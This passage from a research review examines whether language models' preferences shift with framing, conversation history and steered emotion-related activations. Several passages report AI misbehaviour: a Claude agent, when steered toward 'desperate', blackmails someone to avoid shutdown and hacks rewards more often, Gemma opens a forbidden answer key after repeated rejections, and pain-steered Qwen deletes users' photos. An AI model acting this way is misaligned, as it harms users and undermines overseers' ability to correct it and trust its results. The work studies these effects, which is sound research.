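*LLMs Contain Multitudes* reports that exchange rates between outcomes shifted 2.47-fold at the median. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's fitted utility by the other's in each of the five settings, ignoring minus signs, and then divided the largest of the five results by the smallest. The models' medians over all pairs ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude, and 2.47 is the average of the five medians.

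This measure would exceed 1 even for a model whose preferences never changed. Every fitted utility contains some error, so the five results would differ, and the measure divides the largest by the smallest. If the errors were independent and typically 10% of each utility, the median pair would appear to shift about 1.4-fold. Errors of about 28% would produce 2.47 without any real change. Running one setting five times and calculating the same ratio would provide a baseline, but Trhlik and colleagues don't report one for the exchange rates.

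In another of their experiments, Qwen3-30B had to choose immediately, without writing anything first, and its median shift fell from 2.33 to 1.36. The 1.36 includes both real changes and noise, so noise alone probably adds less than that when answers are immediate. The researchers conclude that reasoning amplifies the effect of the setting, but it may also make the choices more random. In the country experiment, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answer in both orders 82% of the time with reasoning and 88% without. When it answered immediately, the number of significant tests rose from 22 to 41 of 60. For Qwen, the share of significant rank changes fell from 29.4% to 18.8% without reasoning, so reasoning probably did enlarge the real shifts in that model.

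Utilities near zero cause a different problem, because small changes in them produce large changes in exchange rates. Suppose owing someone $1 has a utility of −0.05 in one setting and −0.20 in another. Both values are trivial, but dividing by them changes every exchange rate fourfold. This helps explain why 5% of pairs in Mistral Small 4 appeared to shift by a factor of more than 155.

The zero point can also move, because Trhlik and colleagues gave "no change from the current state" a utility of zero in every setting. If a setting makes the model dislike the status quo more, all the other utilities rise by the same amount. Utilities of 2 and 1 might become 3 and 2. Their ratio would fall from 2 to 1.5, but the model would choose between those two outcomes exactly as before. Mistral Small 4 did strongly dislike the status quo in the Reddit setting.

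Comparing every outcome with a large sum of money avoids most of the trouble with small denominators. Relative to $1 million or $100 million, the utility of human-life outcomes shifted by a factor of about 1.9. The researchers infer that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double, but that doesn't follow from a ratio of utilities. For example, suppose $1 million has a utility of 1.0 and $100 million a utility of 1.4. If the utility of saving a life rose from 1.0 to 1.4, its monetary equivalent would rise a hundredfold, from $1 million to $100 million, while its utility relative to $1 million would rise only 1.4-fold. The monetary equivalent of a life may have shifted by much more than the published figure, or by less. The changes in rank are much better evidence that the setting matters, because the researchers tested them against noise.

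### A changed preference or a different reader

A model could make different choices in a Reddit post because it values things differently there, or because it has the same values but makes a different guess about what the user expects from the post. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they cannot distinguish these two explanations, but they point out that the measurements depend on the setting in either case.

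The option a model picks for a task may not be the one it prefers. A travel writer who thinks Switzerland is the better place to live may still pick Brazil for a lively video. Claude was much more favourable to a crash in American house prices in the Reddit setting than in the others. It may have been writing for readers who hope to buy a home, or speaking as one of them.

A task setting is partly an instruction and partly information about the audience, so it is not much like an incidental mood. An experimenter could imitate a mood more closely by having the model write a Reddit post and then asking it, in its own voice, to choose between outcomes unrelated to the post.

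### Who is asking

A question can also imply who is asking it and why. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the report it published with the model, contains two tests of this kind.

In the first, the model chose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600. The standard prompt told it that the choice was entirely its own. Anthropic also tried a casual version, a version in which other AI agents would do the tasks the model didn't choose, and versions that asked which task seemed most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful. The rankings correlated at between 0.73 and 0.89, except that the helpfulness ranking correlated with the standard one at only 0.48. Someone can find a task useful and still not want to do it, so the lower correlation reflects a different question rather than unstable preferences.

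The second test changed who was asking. The model had to choose between a change to its own circumstances, such as being able to form lasting relationships, and helping in a minor way, such as saving a user several hours. It received the question in three versions. One was plain, one opened with a statement that Anthropic's model welfare team was asking, and one included a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The table shows how often three models chose the change to their own circumstances.

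| Model | Plain question | Welfare team asking | With the note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

(The system card gives both 83% and 91% as Mythos Preview's result with the welfare team. The order here matches the other two models.)

These shifts are large, and Mythos Preview's answers were otherwise steady. When Anthropic asked the same question 30 times with different wordings and orders, the model's answers differed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. The framing therefore seems to have changed the answers without making them erratic. But mentioning the welfare team suggests which answer would interest the person asking, and the note about training is an argument for one of the options. People also answer differently when an employer's wellbeing officer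 asks about their workload. The three models ranked in the same order in every version, so comparisons between them are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Who benefits

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 found the same effect of framing and also tested whether the model's choices depended on who benefits. The model chose between improving AI systems' circumstances and making those systems more helpful or harmless. Both options affected one conversation in some questions and every copy of the model in others.

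Opus 4.8 gave up even the largest gain in helpfulness 24% of the time when one conversation was at stake and 68% of the time when all copies were. The outcomes differ between the two cases, so this is not a change in preference between states. One reason given in the models' explanations is that giving one copy a say in future training would achieve very little.

A follow-up experiment kept the scale the same and changed only who would benefit. Opus 4.8 chose the improvement in circumstances 44% of the time when it was for itself and 46% of the time when it was for a single other copy. Although these averages are nearly identical, the results for some individual improvements differed widely. The model was 36 percentage points more likely to choose the ability to end a conversation for the other copy than for itself. It was 18 points more likely to choose finding out whether its advice had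 helped when the improvement was for itself.

In about half the cases where recent models chose the improvement in circumstances, they argued in their explanations that it would also be good for the user. When Anthropic left those answers out, Opus 4.8's rate of choosing the improvement fell by only about 4%, so concern for the user does not seem to explain most of the result.

### Who is on the other side of a deal

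A model's preferences can depend on who the other party is, even when the payoffs are the same. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about how people use AI. Some copies were trained on documents saying that users mostly want to help others, and some on documents saying that users mostly want to exploit others. This training changed the weights, so differences between the copies are differences between models rather than between states of one model. Comparing one copy with itself under different descriptions of the other player does show an effect of state.

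The copies then played a trust game like the one in the sports bars. Each copy could send up to $10, which was tripled, and the other player could return some of the tripled money. After seeing a record of ten generous exchanges, the copies trained on exploitative users sent $7.30 to someone described as a person but only $3.70 to someone described as a user of an AI assistant. The copies trained on helpful users sent about $8.60 to both.

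Expected profit does not explain this well. Both kinds of copies predicted that an AI-assistant user with that record would return about $15 if sent the full $10, yet the suspicious copies still sent much less. They may have disliked giving money to such users, or may have failed to connect their forecasts with their choices.

After a record of ten exploitative exchanges, the suspicious copies sent a person 8 cents. They sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much would come back, even though the rest of the money still went to the other player. A poor record is a reason to distrust a person, who may intend to cheat again, but a device has no intentions. A second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, showed a weaker version of the pattern, sending $1.50 when a person decided the return and $3.50 when the device did. For these models, a description of the other player is evidence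 of what that player will do, so the shifts do not require a change in how much the models value money.

### Choices that contradict a stated principle

People often endorse a principle and then act against it. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, looked for the same thing in language models. They wrote 23 questions about general principles, asked each in ten wordings, and then gave the models specific scenarios in which one option followed the principle. Their measure of the gap is

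*D* = |P(principle in the scenarios) − P(principle when asked directly)|

The gap between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often it followed that principle in the scenarios averaged 37.1 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 35.5 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it usually declined to take a side on the general questions.

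In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should be paid according to their contribution. It then had to explain why someone who contributed 5% less than others was demanding an equal bonus. When that person was a colleague, the model chose the explanation that he wanted to maximise his pay. When the prompt used "you" instead and kept the facts the same, the model chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure.

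Many of the gaps are not real contradictions, though. GPT-4.1 agreed that it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but would not have a car swerve into two people to save five. Agreeing to the first does not commit anyone to the second. In another case, the general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while in the scenarios the model had to choose a partner as Peter or as Kate. An opinion about how people behave does not commit the model to choosing the same way.

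Comparing the answers for Peter and Kate reveals more than checking whether either matches the answer to the general question. Both were attractive, earned $80,000 and faced the same trade-off. GPT-4.1 chose the better-looking partner as Peter and the higher-earning one as Kate. It explained Kate's choice in terms of compatibility and never mentioned gender. A model's explanation of its choice may therefore leave out the part of its state that made the difference. Gu and colleagues call the answers in the scenarios revealed preferences, but the model faced no consequences, so they are stated preferences about more specific cases.

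### Values in real conversations

Researchers wrote the questions in all these experiments. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) instead examined 309,815 real conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a job offer. An automated tool based on Claude recorded which of 339 values Claude expressed in each conversation. The researchers then identified values that tended to appear together and summarised them on four scales, including warmth versus rigour and deference versus caution.

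Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, so the differences are not simply due to Hindi speakers asking more personal questions. If two people showed Claude the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, they might get different impressions of how good it is.

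Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities barely changed when they translated the questions. The two results are compatible, since a model can rank outcomes the same way in two languages and still be more encouraging in one of them. Politeness also differs between languages, and a tool that labels values may classify the same remark differently in each.

The differences are modest. The four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, and the average differences between the three Claude models studied were small compared with the variation between conversations. Anthropic adjusted for the task, so the study cannot be used to estimate how much the task contributes to that variation. Anthropic also left the effect of a user's age, profession or region to future work. The best evidence on the effect of who is asking still comes from artificial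 prompts, where the experimenter knows exactly what changed but the model may be able to infer the reason for the change.

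## What happened earlier in the conversation

Models often have to choose partway through a conversation, after the user has thanked them, argued with them or rejected several of their answers. A model doesn't remember those exchanges the way a person would. Each time it replies, it processes the whole conversation as one text, including its own earlier replies. (Software usually stores the intermediate results to save computation, and *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) reports that these can carry traces of steering that the words don't show.)

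A tone can therefore reinforce itself. If the model has written one despairing reply, it is continuing a text in which the assistant despairs, and another despairing reply fits that text well. A stance in an argument can reinforce itself in the same way.

### How a tone builds up

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models impossible number puzzles and ordinary questions, then rejected every answer. Another model rated the distress in each reply from 0 to 10. On the puzzles, Gemma 3 27B's average rating rose from 1.5 in the first reply to 5.5 in the eighth, and distress reached 5 or more in over 70% of its eight-turn conversations. Outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, that happened less than 1% of the time.

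Gemma's distress came from the user's rejections, and it was greater when Gemma could see its own earlier replies. When the user wrote "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answers, Gemma's rating on the puzzles stayed at about 1.7. When the user rejected the answers but a note saying "[Previous response omitted]" replaced each of Gemma's earlier replies, the rating rose only to 3.4. By the fifth turn, about 14% of replies in this variation scored 5 or more, compared with about 80% when Gemma could see what it had written.

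Rejection seems to start the distress, and the model's own replies amplify it. But hiding those replies removed the failed attempts as well as the despairing tone. An experimenter could separate their effects by keeping the attempts and rewording them calmly.

### Editing the model's own replies

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's earlier replies affect its later work. They gave five models 627 tasks, such as writing code or querying a database, and had a simulated user reveal the requirements over several messages. On a scale from 0 to 1, every model scored 0.14 to 0.22 lower this way than when it got all the requirements at once.

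They then took the finished conversations, kept the user's messages, and replaced all the model's replies before the last one with "Acknowledged". The model wrote its final reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, but this small gain combines large effects in opposite directions:

- The score rose by 0.22 on tasks that required calls to other software, and fell by 0.13 on programming tasks, perhaps because the model could no longer see code that it had been building on.
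- DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.15, while the other four models improved.
- Among tasks that a model could only pass or fail, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

A shorter context doesn't explain the gain. In a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original. The score rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version.

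They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements made no difference. Some of the improvements were probably luck, since conversations chosen because they went badly will often go better on a second try. When the researchers retested 60 of the largest effects, 43 were in the same direction in all three runs.

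These scores measure how well the models performed a task, so they can't show a change in preferences. But making the same edit in a preference experiment could show whether a shift depends on what the model itself has said.

### Opinions before and after a long context

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after four activities:

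- a debate with another model, in which each took a side;
- up to ten rounds in which another model tried to persuade them, using a set technique such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy;
- reading political texts of up to 80,000 words;
- researching political topics on the web.

The debates and persuasion covered moral dilemmas and whether to answer potentially unsafe requests. The questions for reading and research came from political surveys. Geng and colleagues measured *stated belief* by having the model pick one of two opposing statements, and *behaviour* by having it choose an action that implied a position. For example, a model might say whether it supports veganism, or choose a restaurant. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage for behaviour. The persuasion column is for persuasion with facts.

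| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
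| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

How much a model's stated beliefs change is a poor guide to how much its behaviour will change. After a debate, GPT-5 changed its statements more often than its actions, while Claude did the opposite. When Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion for these two models, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer.

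Some answers would change if the model were asked again with nothing in between. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated political beliefs after research, so there can't be much of this noise in those answers. There may be more noise in the behaviour figures, none of which is below 8%. The percentages also count changes in every direction. Claude changed 18.4% of its stated beliefs after reading, but the share of conservative answers moved only about 4.5 percentage points towards the politics of the text.

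Even the large shifts aren't much like the effect of a mood. The other model's arguments are relevant information, and a person with stable values might also change their mind after ten rounds of them. To find out whether information explained the effect of reading, the researchers removed up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question. On ten of the questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full conservative texts, and 83% to 90% after reading them without those sentences. They conclude that the broader framing matters more than specific facts. But Grok 4 also changed 77% to 90% of its answers after reading only the related sentences. The remaining text was still political writing, which is relevant to a political question.

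### Does the drift keep growing?

If every reply becomes part of the next prompt, small changes could accumulate without limit. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that they level off. At each turn, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to possible next words with those from GPT-4.1, which had the same conversation in its context along with the original goal. Their measure of the difference is the *KL divergence*:

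*D* = Σ *q*(*y*) ln(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*))

where *q*(*y*) is the tested model's probability for the word *y* and *p*(*y*) is GPT-4.1's. *D* is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

In one task, two Llama 3.1 models and Qwen2 7B had to write three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. In another, they played customers of a shop or an airline. *D* fluctuated but didn't keep rising. To estimate the level it settled at, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

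*D*(next turn) − *D*(this turn) = *a* + *b* × *D*(this turn)

If *b* is negative, *D* tends to fall when it is above −*a*/*b* and rise when it is below. With *a* = 4 and *b* = −0.2, for example, that level is 20. Reminding Llama 3.1 8B of its goal lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6.

The negative slope doesn't show that anything corrects the model, although the researchers interpret it as a restoring force. If *D* varied randomly around a fixed level, an unusually high value would also tend to be followed by a lower one. The measure can also miss a change that both models share. If a gloomy conversation made the tested model and GPT-4.1 equally cautious, *D* would stay the same.

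The two papers are compatible, because a model can change its answers a lot in the first few turns and then stop changing. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports a similar pattern inside eight models, using probes. Over ten turns, the wellbeing estimate fell by 0.63 standard deviations, but only 0.17 of that came after the second turn. The impulsivity estimate rose by 0.64, with 0.14 of that after the second turn. A short conversation may therefore produce most of the change.

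### Which conversations models prefer

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) asks which conversations are good or bad for a model. The study covers 56 models and takes no position on whether they are conscious. Williams (2026) describes its method in detail in *Do bots feel bad?*. The researchers put two transcripts into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, and asked it which one "made you more happy / less sad". They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for hypothetical outcomes.

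Models also rated single conversations from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). Across 42 models, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the scores from the comparisons, and the correlation was higher in larger models.

Pairwise choices don't determine the *zero point* above which an experience counts as positive, so the researchers used another technique to find it. In principle, an experimenter can find the zero point by asking about bundles. If a model prefers two conversations together to the first one alone, the second has positive value.

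| Type of conversation | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Providing therapy | +0.75 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| User attempting a jailbreak | −1.63 |

(A jailbreak is an attempt to get around a model's safety training.)

In another test, models could end a conversation by calling a function. They tended to do so more often in conversations with low scores, but Williams notes that this relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams also suggests that a model might both end a conversation and report being less happy about it because it judges the request inappropriate.

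The Center for AI Safety also created *euphorics* and *dysphorics*, inputs designed to push the scores as high or as low as possible. Some are text, such as a euphoric made for Qwen 2.5 72B that describes warm sunlight, freshly baked bread and a loved one's hand. Others are images that look like noise to people, but models describe the euphoric ones as kittens, smiling women and rainbows. In contrived choices, models preferred a euphoric text to saving a human life.

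### Liking a conversation and choosing differently after it

Most people would rather watch a comedy than fill in a tax return, but that preference doesn't tell you whether they would accept a riskier gamble after the comedy than after the tax return. Similarly, a model may consistently prefer creative work to jailbreak attempts, yet choose between gambles in the same way after either.

In the notation used earlier for mood, *h* is now a conversation and *x* is an outcome unrelated to it. The scores in *AI Wellbeing* compare the values of two conversations, *u*(*h*₁) and *u*(*h*₂). Mood-dependence means that *u*(*x*, *h*₁) ranks outcomes differently from *u*(*x*, *h*₂).

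The main experiment in *AI Wellbeing* could not have detected mood-dependence, because both transcripts are in the context when the model chooses, so it judges the pleasant and the unpleasant conversation in the same state. The function for ending conversations and the choice between a euphoric text and a human life also measure preferences about the conversation.

The effects of euphorics on a model's later behavior come closer to showing that earlier context changes unrelated preferences. The researchers trained these inputs only on forced choices, yet they also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness and made their replies more positive in tone. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the study, the images also produced "dramatic shifts" in downstream tasks, for which it gives no figures, and did not harm the models' capabilities. These results don't establish that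 unrelated preferences changed, because a cheerful tone doesn't show what a model would choose, and capability tests measure whether it gives correct answers rather than what it prefers.

### Choices after an unpleasant conversation

Very few studies have measured the same preferences before and after a pleasant or unpleasant conversation unrelated to them. In an early, similar experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer questions after writing an anxious text, but a single piece of writing only loosely resembles a conversation. Ho and colleagues also introduced emotion only once, and left emotions that develop during the interaction to future work.

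In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026), six commercial models talked to users who were considering a premature decision. Over 324 conversations, the models' endorsement of the decision averaged 18.6 out of 100 when the user was neutral and 31.5 when the user was distressed. This is a substantial effect, but the user has to live with the decision, so their distress is relevant to it. The higher endorsement might also be a way of comforting them.

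Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a conversation's after-effects in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*. They gave Gemma 3 27B up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then an opportunity to misbehave. It could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open a forbidden answer key, agree with a false statement or give up. It misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies and 65% of the time after seven rejections.

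Nearly all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. Frustration may explain this, but rejection is also evidence that the model's own attempts are failing, which makes the key more useful. A student whose concern for honesty and marks never changed might start to cheat for the same reason.

Jhaveri and colleagues found that after the rejections, Gemma was no worse at a different task, correcting errors in arithmetic. The despairing tone didn't last either. In a related experiment, one neutral turn brought the frustration rating back to nearly zero, although the model still scored higher for negative feelings on a questionnaire. If a mood is a state that carries over into unrelated activities, these results provide little evidence of one, but the arithmetic task tested only the model's ability, not its preferences.

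### An experiment that would measure mood-dependence

An experimenter could test directly whether a conversation changes unrelated preferences:

1. Choose options that have nothing to do with the conversation, such as gambles or ways to divide money between two strangers, and fit the model's utilities in a fresh chat.
2. Prepare many pairs of conversations about the same tasks, with the same attempts and the same verdicts on them. In one of each pair the user is friendly, and in the other contemptuous. Matching the verdicts prevents the model from learning more about its own ability in one version than in the other.
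3. End both versions with the same neutral message that changes the subject.
4. Make many copies of each conversation and ask one question in each copy, so that no answer can influence another.
5. Fit separate utilities after the friendly and the contemptuous conversations, and count the circular preferences in each, to tell changed preferences from disrupted choice.

Even two batches of friendly conversations would produce slightly different utilities, by chance or because the conversations differ in other ways. The difference in utilities between friendly and contemptuous conversations has to be larger than that to count as an effect of mood.

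The experimenter can also change the model's own replies, as Li and colleagues did. If the model's preferences shift after a user treats it with contempt, but not when the experimenter replaces its upset replies with calm ones, the shift depends on how the model replied to the insults and not just on the insults themselves.

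## Emotion-related activity inside the model

An earlier conversation can affect a model's choice only through the activations the model computes from it. Researchers can measure those activations and change them without changing the text. Psychologists can't intervene as directly, because they can't add a known amount of sadness to a person's brain. This research concerns what emotion-related activity does inside a model, and does not establish that a model feels anything.

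### How to extract an emotion vector

An *emotion vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to an emotion concept, such as "calm" or "hostile". Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. They did this in four steps:

1. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, in which a character experiences it.
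2. They recorded the model's activations on each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the activations over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common.
4. They removed the main patterns of variation that also occur in emotionally neutral text.

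Researchers can then measure how far the model's activations point in that direction, which indicates how active the concept is. They can also use the vector to steer the model.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, although the user sounded equally cheerful. The vectors vary mainly along a scale from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and the emotions' positions on this scale correlate at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant they are.

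Stories about anger contain angry language, so a vector made from them may partly represent the vocabulary. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2026) avoids this by using input texts with no emotion words and guiding the model to express different emotions in response. Differences in the activations should then come from expressing the emotion rather than from the input.

### Steering the value of one option

To test whether emotion vectors affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and asked Claude which it would prefer from each pair. They asked about every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions, and converted the answers into Elo scores. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

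They then measured how active each emotion vector was when the model processed the name of an activity. Activities that more strongly activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that more strongly activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

The researchers also steered the model to test whether the emotion vectors influence its choices. They added a vector to the activations on the words for half of the activities, at half the activations' typical size, and asked all the questions again. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities start out evenly matched on the usual Elo scale, raising one by 212 points means the model chooses it 77% of the time, and lowering it by 303 means the model chooses it 15% of the time. Across 35 emotion vectors,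 the more positively a vector had originally correlated with preference, the more steering with it tended to raise scores (r = 0.85).

The steering results are good evidence that emotion-related activity can change a model's stated preferences, but they don't show the effect of a mood. The steering acted on the words for one option and changed the model's preference for that option. To test the effect of a mood, researchers would have to steer the model's whole state and see whether its ranking of the options changed.

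The steering may also have changed what the model took an activity to be. With "hostile" added to the words, formatting tables might have seemed threatening to the model. In that case, its preferences could have stayed the same while its beliefs about the activity changed.

### A difference that the text doesn't show

Anthropic's experiment applied steering to words in the question. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Cameron Berg and Caspar Kaiser steered the model earlier in the conversation and stopped steering before they asked it to choose. *Valence* is psychologists' term for how positive or negative a state is. Their steering vector was the difference between a model's average activations on passages about four positive states, such as relief, and on passages about four negative states, such as dread.

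The method relies on the *KV cache*, the stored results of processing earlier text, which a model uses when it generates a new word. Steering during one part of the conversation changes the results stored for that part, and the change remains after the steering stops.

The main test works as follows:

1. Without any steering, the model writes six short descriptions of each of two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2".
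2. The researchers have the model process the finished text again, and steer it only during the passages about one zone, which they pick at random.
3. They switch the steering off and ask which zone the model would like to continue in.
4. They compare the answer with the one the model gives when it processes the same text with no steering at all.

Every visible word is the same in both versions. Berg and Kaiser measure the preference for the steered zone as

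*m* = ln *p*(steered zone) − ln *p*(other zone)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each name. The effect of the hidden difference is *m* with the steered cache minus *m* with the unsteered one. In one session that they print in full, full positive steering raised *m* from 1.78 to 3.53. The odds in favour of the steered zone therefore rose from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1, or from 86% to 97%. The model would probably have chosen that zone anyway, but a shift of the same size would turn an even choice into an 85% preference.

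Berg and Kaiser tested seven open models. In five, more positive steering reliably made the model favour the zone and more negative steering made it avoid the zone. They found no robust effect in the other two, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B. When they also asked which zone the model would rather avoid and combined the two answers, the valence vector had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models. But in Qwen3-32B the effect came entirely from the question about avoiding, and in Gemma it shrank at the highest doses.

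Gemma 3 27B is also the model whose writing became so distressed when Soligo and colleagues rejected its answers. A model can therefore write very emotionally without showing a reliable effect of hidden valence on its choices.

Several checks make it unlikely that the steering simply damaged the model's memory of a zone. Most of the models could still repeat the descriptions accurately. The effect also appeared without descriptions, when the model had processed only the name of each zone. Vectors for other contrasts, such as indoors and outdoors, had smaller effects in the five models.

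The word "hidden" could mislead here, because a model normally computes its cache from the text alone, so two identical conversations leave essentially the same cache. Berg and Kaiser could make the caches differ only by steering the model. Their result shows that a cache can carry valence that affects a later choice, but not that ordinary conversations leave a mood in the cache that is absent from the text.

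Like Anthropic's experiment, this one is also limited because the steering made one zone more attractive than the other, as a pleasant meal makes someone want to return to a restaurant. Berg and Kaiser suggest applying their method to choices between real tasks or outcomes. A test of mood would also require the steered passage to be unrelated to every option.

### When the link to choice appears in training

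The developers of OLMo 2 32B, one of the seven models, published copies of it from several stages of training. Berg and Kaiser gave each copy the same conversations and steered it with the same vector. In the base model, which had only learned to predict text, hidden valence had almost no effect on choice. The effect was still small after the next stage, in which the model learned to imitate example answers. It grew to about its final size during *direct preference optimisation*, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one.

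The valence vector's direction barely changed between the base model and the finished one, with a cosine similarity above 0.995 (1 would mean identical directions). This suggests that the base model already represented good and bad states, and that later training connected this representation to the model's choices. However, the evidence comes from a single series of models, and the connection may appear at a different stage in other developers' models.

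### How long the activity lasts

A person's bad mood can last for hours after its cause has gone, but emotion vectors often change between one phrase and the next. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the vectors' activity at the end of a user's message with their activity just before Claude's reply, using messages likely to make Claude react differently from the user. The two were barely correlated (0.11), while the activity just before the reply correlated strongly with the reply's emotional content (0.87). The vectors therefore seem to track whichever emotion matters for the next few words.

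Some emotional context does carry over. In another test, a user said that a marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in the same words either way. When the marriage had been hard, the "happy" vector was less active throughout the description, and the gap was especially large just before Claude's reply.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent neural activity that holds the Assistant's emotional state. But a model can look back at the emotion-related activity stored for earlier text and use it when relevant. A person with no lasting moods could behave similarly by rereading their diary before every decision. Berg and Kaiser's experiment supports this explanation, because the steering stopped before the choice and could affect it only through the stored results. Berg and Kaiser also cite work by Sauers and others, who detected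 traces of brief emotional steering hundreds of tokens later.

The visible signs of an emotion can disappear sooner than that, as Gemma's frustration did after one neutral turn. A short-lived effect can still resemble a mood, since the football fans' happiness also rose and fell with the score. More importantly, a fan stays excited without having to recall the touchdown, while a model has to retrieve what it stored about the earlier text.

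### How much of the model's behaviour it changes

A person's mood can affect unrelated choices, but not all of them. In the sports bars, happiness had a clear effect only on charitable donations, so it would be unfair to require a model's mood to change every choice.

In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, Claude acts as an agent that could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Steering it towards "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. The same vector also raised the rate of *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored, from 5% to 70%. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether the emotion is pleasant. Psychologists found something similar in people when they studied bad moods separately, since different bad moods had different effects.

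Williams also discusses an experiment by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, who used rewards to train a small model to find its way through a maze of symbols with no emotional meaning. They then extracted a direction for landing on a penalised square. Adding that direction made the model less confident about factual questions, more likely to refuse requests and more likely to interrupt its calculations with doubts. It had the same effects on copies that had not been trained on the maze, so the training seems to have used something already in the model.

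Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, steered a model throughout a conversation and gave it choices between two buttons. Their vector came from the difference between sentences about pain, including grief and humiliation, and sentences about other things, such as fear or harmless bodily sensations. They found such a direction in all 25 open models they examined. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 32B chose the first of the two options, in per cent. (They had first trained it to stop replying that an AI has no feelings.)

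| Choice | No steering | Random vector | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0 | 13 | 3 | 59 | 75 |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 83 |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0 | 19 | 16 | 61 | 94 |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1 | 15 | 15 | 36 | 88 |
| Send a false answer, or the accurate one | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
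| Give a low-effort answer, or a thorough one | 3 | 10 | 14 | 5 | 15 |

The steering acted on the model's whole state instead of on one option, and nothing in the prompt told the model to pretend to be in pain. It therefore imitates a mood more closely than steering the name of an activity does. The effect was also fairly specific, since the model became destructive but not dishonest and answered factual questions as accurately as before.

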